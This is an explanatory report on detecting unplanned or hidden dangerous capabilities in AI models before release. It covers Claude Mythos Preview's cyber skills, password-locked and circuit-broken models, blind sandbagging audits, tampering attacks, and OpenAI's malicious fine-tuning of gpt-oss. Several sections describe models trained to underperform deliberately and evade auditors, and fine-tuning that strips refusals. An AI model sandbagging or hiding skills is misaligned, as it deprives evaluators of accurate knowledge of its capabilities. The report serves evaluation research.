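1. The scientist looks at a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, with code to set and score them.
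2. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it is not "interestingly new".
3. The subject attempts the tasks several times.
4. The results go into an archive, as a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and as a weakness if it fails consistently.

Over 5,000 rounds in which GPT-4o both wrote and attempted the tasks, it produced 1,330 new ones for about 10 cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and interpreting legal texts. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid.

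The search was far from complete when it stopped, as about a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new. The results also depended on which model acted as the scientist. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that role, the search found 2,873 tasks for the same subject, in 46 groups, many of them more abstract and unusual. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several scientists. All the tasks were single exchanges of text, so a skill that needs a command line and many steps would not have shown up. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a similar loop that mixes completely new tasks with harder versions of earlier ones.

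Scoring is the weakest part of the method. A program can check tasks with one correct answer, but GPT-4o judged the more open-ended ones. Its verdicts mostly matched the human reviewers', though it was slightly too generous. They agreed less on tasks that people rated very difficult, and tasks that test dangerous skills are likely to be among those.

For a developer like Tern's, the archive is most useful as a list of areas to test further. If it showed that Tern could reliably debug programs for industrial controllers, a security specialist might see that the model could use the same skill to find flaws to attack, and add the missing test. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method alongside existing safety tests, with people still reviewing the results.

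### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

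Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software before such models became widely available. It set aside $100 million to cover their use of the model.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its skill at them arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If so, the capability was unplanned. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public test of exploit-writing was difficult enough to measure the model's ability when they announced it, so they had the model look for new flaws in real software. Harder tests appeared within weeks, including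 one that gives models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process in 21 cases, and no other model did so even once under the same conditions.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It got through 22 steps on average, a little over a third more than the 16 completed by the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Much as in the ten-step attack on the pump controller, complete takeovers increased more sharply than average progress.

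The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The result may also understate the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the computing limit. The model failed a second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, after getting stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. In a later result, the version that Anthropic's partners received completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Some outside evaluators had first tested a weaker internal version, so the model may have changed between the two results.

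*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recorded this later result and combined scores from about 15 security benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at writing exploits (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded more than three times as many serious flaws as in 2025, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI also mentions a startup's claim that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

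Outsiders have speculated that Anthropic did train the model on cyberattacks, which would also explain the jump in exploit-writing. Attacks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and earns a reward for each success, because a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had practice environments for programming, and the model's security scores rose much more than most of its others. The uneven scores don't prove this explanation, because a general improvement in coding could also produce a sharp rise on tasks where every step has to succeed.

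If Anthropic's account is right, models can learn to write exploits as a by-product of ordinary improvement at programming. Tern is a coding model, so its developer should expect it to have some of this skill even though nobody aimed for it, and should treat improving code scores as a reason to repeat the security tests. The developer's training goals would be a poor guide to what needs testing.

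If targeted training explains the jump, the case provides little evidence about sudden emergence, because a company that trains a model to attack software can expect it to improve. But that explanation would be more worrying for open-weight releases, because someone with a strong open-weight coding model, practice environments and enough computing power could do the same training themselves. A low exploit score on release day would then show only that nobody had yet trained the model this way.

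On either account, testers were already looking for hacking skills. The AI Security Institute had been testing models for them since 2023, and Anthropic was looking for them too. The surprise was how good the model was. The case is therefore evidence that testers can spot a large gain in a skill they already watch, but we learn little from it about whether they would notice one in a domain nobody had considered.

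Because Mythos Preview was hosted, Anthropic could choose who used it and keep learning from that use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before wider use inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model and the company was monitoring it. An open-weight developer would have to catch such behaviour in internal use before publishing. Restricted access also provides only a limited delay. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this strength to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

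### Naming the task and recognising the danger

The forecasting methods work best on a danger that someone already suspects, so they would not have led Tern's developer to industrial controllers. Fine-tuning a small model requires examples of the task, and extrapolating from rare outputs requires a description of the output to look for.

Automated discovery and the replay of old conversations can turn up capabilities that no one named in advance, but a person or a model must still recognise them as dangerous. As with repeated sampling, this is easier in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic could run Mythos Preview on real software and count the working exploits. But a judge with less knowledge of biology than the model it is judging could classify a dangerous protocol as a routine success, or mistake a fluent but useless one for evidence of real skill.

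## Experiments in which the hidden capability is known

Even on the right task, a low score can mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the elicitation was weak. Only people who already know what the model can do can tell which. Some researchers therefore plant a capability, deliberately hiding a skill in a model and then measuring how much of it each elicitation method recovers. Only this kind of study can compare what a method elicits with what the model can actually do.

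### How a password lock works

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid a capable model's skills behind a password. They collected answers to the same questions from strong sources and from a much weaker model, then trained the capable model on both. It learned to give good answers when a question included the password and to imitate the weak model when it didn't.

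The score with the password shows what the model can do, so experimenters can work out how much of the hidden skill a method has found:

- recovery = (score after elicitation − score without the password) / (score with the password − score without the password)

Suppose Tern's developer locks its skill with controllers, so that it solves 60% of the exercises with the password and 10% without. If a team without the password gets Tern to solve 45%, it has recovered 35 of the 50 hidden points, or 70%. The remaining gap is 15 points, which nobody could calculate for an ordinary model.

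### A few good demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four kinds of task: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the fault in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers, or demonstrations, without the password. For tasks that required long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill. The multiple-choice exam took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model learns much less from a single letter than from a full solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

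Fine-tuning often failed to recover the full capability when the demonstrations were poor. The experimenters trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. The locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below the level they reached with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude model, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such tests.

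If nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can check answers, evaluators can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the experimenters trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and at explaining faults in code. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely solved the problems, so there were few correct answers to reward. Tern's evaluators could use the same approach for controllers, but only if Tern sometimes succeeds by luck. It would work less well for biology, where answers are harder to check.

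The locks may also have been shallow, since Greenblatt and colleagues added them to models that had already finished their main training. On two of the four tasks, even training on more of the weak model's answers slightly raised the score. As a check, they built tiny models with the lock in place from the start of training. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small.

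### Circuit-broken models

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared fine-tuning with cheaper methods. The hidden skills were answering multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction and writing programs. The methods included:

- few-shot prompting, which puts several solved examples in the prompt
- prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer
- activation steering, which adds a fixed push to the model's internal activations while it runs
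- anti-refusal training, which teaches the model to comply with harmful requests
- fine-tuning on correct answers

Few-shot prompting and prefilling worked fairly well on the multiple-choice questions, and combinations of methods did better. Steering failed. The experimenters also built models whose hidden capabilities were harder to recover, which they called circuit-broken. Combined methods still recovered the capability on multiple-choice questions, but only anti-refusal training and fine-tuning recovered the programming skill. The study recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

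Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, explain why circuit-broken models are harder to unlock. Each layer of a language model reads a running sum of activations and adds to it. In models with simpler locks, early layers add a signal to withhold the answer. This signal lies along a single direction in the sum, and a later layer reads it and determines the answer. The model answers correctly if someone resets the sum's value along that direction after the early layers write the signal but before the later layer reads it. This worked in 28 of 33 runs on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a median recovery of 96%.

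Circuit-breaking adds a further round of training that pushes the model's internal state away from its normal value whenever the password is missing. Many layers each alter the whole state, so if an evaluator corrects one layer, the next layers disrupt the state again. Tan and colleagues could not restore the skill by resetting the signal at any single layer, but they did restore it by replaying the activations that the password produces at every layer at once. An evaluator looking for an unplanned capability has no password, so they cannot use this method.

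### Steering catches up with fine-tuning

Activation steering may have failed in *The Elicitation Game* because of how the experimenters applied it. Le, Tan and Williams-King found in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) that a fixed push often does not move the signal far enough. In one small model, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the signal had moved about 60% of the way to its unlocked value, and then jumped. Their method, reference-grafting, measures the unlocked value and sets the signal to exactly that value at a few well-chosen layers.

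On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reference-grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden skill at multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. (Recovery passes 100% when the model does better after elicitation than it did with the password.) Grafting also recovered 99% and 94% on two locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, and 44% on a third model. A method that had failed became as good as the recommended one in about 18 months. Any method that an open-weight developer's evaluators try without success could likewise become effective after the model is released.

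The figures make the method look more useful than it would be in a real test, because Le and colleagues measured the unlocked value with the password switched on. They needed only two to five pairs of locked and unlocked examples, but evaluators of an ordinary model have no unlocked examples. When the team estimated the direction without the password in a small model, recovery fell to about 28%. The method recovered almost nothing when they took the direction from a model instructed to underperform and applied it to a model fine-tuned to underperform.

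Grafting worked poorly on circuit-broken models, and in one case so did fine-tuning. On a small circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, grafting made the score slightly worse and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89% when they checked only which answer the model ranked highest. When the model generated text freely, much of it was incoherent, and the true recovery was 35%. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate what a user would get from a model.

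### When fine-tuning does worse than a prompt

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on four Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Weight-level results are averages of five runs.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
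|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Five examples in a prompt drew out far more of the hidden capability from the password-locked models than full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken base model, and no method reached 40% on the circuit-broken instruct model. The last row shows the team's own method, which looks for attention heads (small components that move information between parts of the text) whose activity becomes less coordinated when the model withholds answers. It then trains small adjustments to those heads alone and does not need the password.

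These results do not refute the earlier ones, because the fine-tuning was different. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from a general exam, whereas *The Elicitation Game* locked its models on questions about weapons. Their main experiments, which were on other models, used only four demonstrations. If the locked models also got about that many, the poor result is less surprising, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Results also varied widely between runs. Full fine-tuning of the password-locked base model averaged 28% with a standard deviation of 17 points, so a single run could have looked like a success or a complete failure.

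A developer might well make the same choices when good demonstrations of a dangerous task are scarce or unsafe to produce. A report that evaluators "fine-tuned the model and found nothing" therefore means little unless it gives the number of demonstrations, their source and how much the results varied between runs. Also trying a prompt takes almost no effort and would have prevented a serious underestimate in this case.

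### A blind search

In most of these experiments, the people testing the methods knew which models had a lock. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI withheld this information from the testers. One team prepared models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to identify the underperforming ones without knowing how many there were or how the first team had trained them.

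The game used ten models in all. In a trial round with five simple models, the searchers caught one of the two that were underperforming and became moderately suspicious of the other. They did not accuse any of the three harmless models.

The final round was much harder. Two of its five models, Cedar and Oak, were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.3 that imitated a much smaller Llama model. Cedar underperformed on many tests, while Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises. Two of the three harmless models had odd habits, such as switching languages, that made them look suspicious. The third, Yew, was the smaller Llama model with extra layers that did nothing.

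The searchers first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations. They then had another 80 person-hours when they could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be underperforming on purpose.

| Model | Truth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforming on many tests | 25% | 96% |
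| Oak | Underperforming on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The searchers judged one of the five models correctly before fine-tuning and two after it. The rules rewarded confident answers, which probably made the percentages more extreme. At first the searchers wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model because it had learned from a weaker model's real answers. The searchers suspected Yew because they expected more from a model of its apparent size.

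The researchers fine-tuned Cedar on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from the test. Cedar's scores then rose sharply across several tests, which changed the researchers' minds about it.

Fine-tuning can mislead testers when the training tasks don't cover the hidden skill, as happened with Oak. The searchers ran out of time to train Oak on a capture-the-flag exercise, so they trained it on other tasks and saw no improvement on capture-the-flag. They took this as a sign that Oak was harmless and dropped their correct suspicion. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one capture-the-flag demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training on other tasks had worked for Cedar because it was underperforming in almost every area, whereas Oak's hidden skill was confined to one. An unplanned skill such as Tern's with controllers could be equally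 narrow, and Tern's developer would then have to fine-tune on controller exercises to find it.

Anti-refusal training did not raise any model's scores, although it had unlocked programming skill in *The Elicitation Game*. Earlier experiments had often used training examples closer to the tests, which may explain the difference. The result suggests that helpful-only versions may comply with requests but still perform below their ability.

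Taylor and colleagues do not give a detection rate, because they had only ten models and one team of searchers. Only four of the ten models were underperforming, so even finding all four would have left a wide range of possible values for the search's sensitivity. The searchers also had limited time, and the team that built the models knew what kinds of methods to expect.

The results are more encouraging for developers who want to know what a model can do than for those who want to know whether it is hiding a capability. Training on one demonstration from the right test recovered the full hidden skill in every underperforming model. It also raised the scores of some harmless models, including Baobab, which gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. These gains caused false alarms for the searchers, but they are useful information for a developer about to publish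 weights, because users could get the same improvement by fine-tuning the model the same way.

### Modifying a model to bound what prompts can do

Evaluators cannot try every prompt, but they might find a stronger kind of attack that prompts rarely outperform. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea using tampering, which it defines as any change to a model's weights or activations.

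The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They then applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training intended to remove knowledge from a model. They saved copies at several stages and added one model that others had published, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model with five methods that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model itself.

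The most successful unlearning method was circuit breaking, which reduced the score to 26%, about what random guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

Fine-tuning recovered over 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that had left the model useful, using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One method resisted most fine-tuning attacks, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model had trouble writing fluently.

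On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. AISI then supplied a private prompt attack it had kept from the researchers working on the unlearned models, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. So a developer can use a fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, but not as a guarantee. The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because all of them came from the same original and most were successive copies from eight training runs.

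This kind of bound is more useful for a hosted model, because users of open weights can fine-tune the model themselves with far more than 128 examples and may exceed the evaluators' result. Che and colleagues note that Meta reported no tampering attacks in its safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3, whose weights it published.

### How far planted skills resemble unplanned ones

Whoever plants a skill knows what to test for. Even in the blind game, the team that built the models gave the searchers a list of tests that included Oak's hidden skill. Planted skills, like other positive controls, therefore provide no information about domains that nobody tests.

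A planted skill may be easier to recover than an unplanned one. Experimenters usually start with a model that already performs well, and often train it to do even better at the task, so good answers are easy to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that closing a naturally occurring gap between what a model can do and what it does may take many more demonstrations, and that reinforcement learning may have fewer successes to reinforce. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that ordinary password locks are too easy to break to be a good test of elicitation, and they built a hardened model that resisted much better.

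In other ways a planted skill may be harder to recover. Nobody has trained Tern to hide its skill with controllers, so a debugger or a clearer prompt might be enough to reveal it. The team behind Cedar and Oak built those models to defeat the searchers. A model that withholds a skill by reasoning about the test could also leave signs of this in its written reasoning. Cedar and Oak left none, because they had learned to underperform without such reasoning. But a model that can reason about the test might also adapt to attempts to draw the skill out.

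The score with the password can also understate the model's capability, because it shows only what the model can do in response to a good prompt, and further training or new tools could raise it. For Oak, the password added only 13 percentage points on capture-the-flag exercises, while one demonstration added about 35. Evaluators can therefore recover the full password score without finding the most that users could get from the weights.

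The small size of the models is another reason for caution. Most have between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the largest have 70 billion, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. Most of the tasks involve answering a question that has one correct answer or writing a short program, and evaluators can score both with little effort. Apart from the capture-the-flag exercises, few tasks resemble the long attacks on networks that evaluators now set for leading models. An expert could need days to produce a good demonstration of such an attack.

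## Worst-case fine-tuning studies done before release

The experiments with planted capabilities suggest that fine-tuning on the right task is the best way to find out what a model can do. Before publishing an ordinary model, developers can test it the same way, by fine-tuning it as an attacker would. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work and calls the method malicious fine-tuning. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated the danger from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although an attacker can train those refusals away.

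OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, cover three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a threshold called High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and whether it would then be more dangerous than models already available.

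### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

The imagined attacker understands machine learning, can collect training data on dangerous subjects, and has good reinforcement learning software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few outsiders could match.

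According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Because the attacker is rich, the assumption that they could not build such a model depends more on expertise than on money.

The researchers first trained the model not to refuse, using an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

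### Training for biology

OpenAI trained the biology version with a web browser because it had earlier found that browsing raises scores on biological-risk tests. The training used public question sets in biology and chemistry and OpenAI's internal ones, including a set on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up in the laboratory or from colleagues. Early experiments showed that the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. The researchers therefore used o3, a leading hosted model from OpenAI, to insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

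They tested the result in four ways:

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about unwritten know-how | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published procedure | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
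| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in one of 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

The expert scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are the 80th percentile of individual experts, but the 80% on Tacit Knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers. An individual expert at the 80th percentile got only 63% on that test, which every model in the comparison beat. Part of the gain on the long-answer test came from ending the refusals, since the released version declined those questions and scored zero.

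SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on pathogens, laboratory methods, virology and rare expert knowledge. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio finished its tests before the newer open-weight models Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. When OpenAI added these models to its own tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the tests. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, on which gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other open models even before fine-tuning.

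The researchers also tried having many copies of the model vote on each answer, which did not help. They then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. OpenAI had cut several biology data sets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but had not done so for o4-mini. Once the researchers had removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well on the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that an attacker would not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. They did not try such training, however, and they list restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out as one way to improve the model's performance.

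### Training for cyberattacks

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges covering cryptography, forensics, web applications and other areas. The model could use a web browser and a command line with standard hacking tools. To keep it from looking up solutions, the researchers had o3 search for every site that published one and then blocked those sites.

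They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the attacker must carry out a whole operation. In the hardest range, the model must move through several of an online shop's machines, using leaked passwords and a flaw in how the website queries its database.

This training made little difference. The score on professional challenges, which counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, rose by less than the margin of error. OpenAI puts the score 3 percentage points below o3's. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but the model card reports none.

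In biology, most of the improvement had come from removing refusals and from browsing, but neither helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests. The trained version did not use the browser 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes in using its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

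Fine-tuning on successful solutions by a precursor of o3 did not help. Having the model propose several commands at each step and choose the best did not help much either. None of the alternative methods added more than four percentage points.

An attacker could also simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores at different numbers of attempts, k:

- share of challenges solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

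Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α accounts for how much repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 367 attempts are worth only about 19 independent ones. The researchers estimated from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

This extrapolation is rough because the formula assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If a third of the challenges are beyond it, no number of attempts will get it to 75%. Whether 367 attempts are practical also depends on the attacker's situation. Someone looking for flaws in open-source code can make that many on their own equipment without anyone noticing, and so can someone who has bought the same pump controller as the waterworks they plan to attack. On a live network, that many attempts would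 probably expose the attacker.

### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either domain, even after fine-tuning. The results contributed to the decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release may slightly increase the biological capability available from open models.

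The argument relies heavily on the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. But o3 was not far below High in biology. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, points out that o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. A model slightly weaker than o3 could therefore also be close to the threshold. The reassuring evidence comes mainly from the two tests of finding faults in procedures, a skill for which the researchers had to make their own training data. If the errors o3 invented for that data differ from the ones people make in the laboratory, an attacker with better examples might get a higher score.

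Outsiders cannot tell how much margin was left. METR asked for clear criteria for High, and OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement from test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them.

A more obvious objection is that OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the open models used for comparison. Wallace and colleagues reply that most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that scored higher really was more capable. This is a good answer on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists, because fine-tuning the rivals could only have made gpt-oss look less exceptional. It does not cover other things that make a model attractive to an attacker. The researchers mention how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, and gpt-oss-120b fits on a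 single 80-gigabyte chip.

The cybersecurity result is weaker evidence than it looks because the model failed mostly from a lack of general skill at long tasks, which people across the industry are trying to improve for ordinary reasons. If it had lacked knowledge of hacking instead, an attacker would have needed to supply that knowledge. A scaffold that tracks time and retries failed steps could help an attacker as much as an office worker. Retries alone made a large difference in the ten-step attack on the pump controller.

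Wallace and colleagues argue that more training added little because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. This explanation is more convincing for training than for scaffolds, since they used only basic scaffolds and cite earlier studies in which models did better with ones that record progress and hand parts of the task to other agents. Their training challenges also didn't include any flaws in real software that were unknown to its makers.

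The researchers did not fine-tune for the third tracked danger, AI that speeds up AI research, because they judged that gpt-oss was far from the High level in this area and that further training was unlikely to make much difference. They had some evidence for this, since both the released version and the one without refusals had been tested on software engineering and research skill, and the model had already trained on many such tasks. The small gain in cybersecurity, which also depends on programming and work as an agent, makes the judgement plausible too. But it is still a prediction, and the purpose of the study was to replace such predictions with measurements.

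No one fine-tuned gpt-oss for anything outside the three categories either. Wallace and colleagues say that it may have unintended effects in areas they did not measure. The study could have found a skill like Tern's with industrial controllers only if some of the capture-the-flag challenges happened to require it.

### What outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. OpenAI later said it wanted outsiders to check the work rather than repeat it because the fine-tuning took so many resources. The reviewers read an early draft and details of the training data, and METR also received transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini. They could then question the researchers for an hour.

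OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It received 22 and acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six as urgent. METR counts five of those six as done and the other, on the criteria for High, as partly done.

The review improved the study. METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, the test that mattered most, and OpenAI added procedures in which o3 had inserted errors. METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated the models' performance. At the reviewers' request, OpenAI separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. It rejected a proposal to use the best of several answers on every test because it expected little gain.

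METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR says that its conclusions did not change but that it removed one comparison between the published paper and the confidential draft. The comparison concerned OpenAI's response on the criteria for High.

METR was also not asked about anyone with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would have better data than a lone attacker and no wish to harm anyone, but a novice could download those weights. An open-weight release permits this without OpenAI's approval.

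### Inkling, a model made for fine-tuning

Thinking Machines, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Inkling has about a trillion parameters and accepts text, images and sound (Hugging Face, *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*). A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed two weeks later. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company was focusing on customers who want to adapt a model rather than on beating competitors' scores.

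Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test. The company's own suite covered dangerous knowledge and its practical use, other kinds of misuse, and harmful prompts paired with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on self-harm and child safety.
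- FAR.AI tried to draw out skills relevant to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being under evaluation.

Finally, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and tested these versions for dangerous skills. It found that they gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

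The account includes no scores, and the software developer Simon Willison remarked that the model card was much shorter than those he had come to expect from American AI laboratories. Without scores, readers cannot tell whether "comparable" means a one-point difference or a ten-point difference on a noisy test. The gpt-oss study reports that the model was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests, so readers can decide whether that gap matters.

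Thinking Machines covered more kinds of danger than OpenAI had in its fine-tuning study. It also had to consider images, because a novice could show Inkling a photograph of a failed experiment. OpenAI had said that gpt-oss's text-only design limited the model's usefulness in a laboratory. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's ability to read images, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful skills easier to use.

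The fine-tuning was less thorough. The company says it trained the models to comply but did not try to make them better at dangerous tasks. This kind of training did not expose the hidden skills in the blind auditing game. The omission matters more for Inkling than for most models because the company expects users to train it on specialised data.

Skipping this step may have made little practical difference. Cybersecurity training hardly improved gpt-oss, and Inkling's makers could point to stronger open models that attackers already had. But gpt-oss had already been through a long course of reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to a model released as a starting point for further training.

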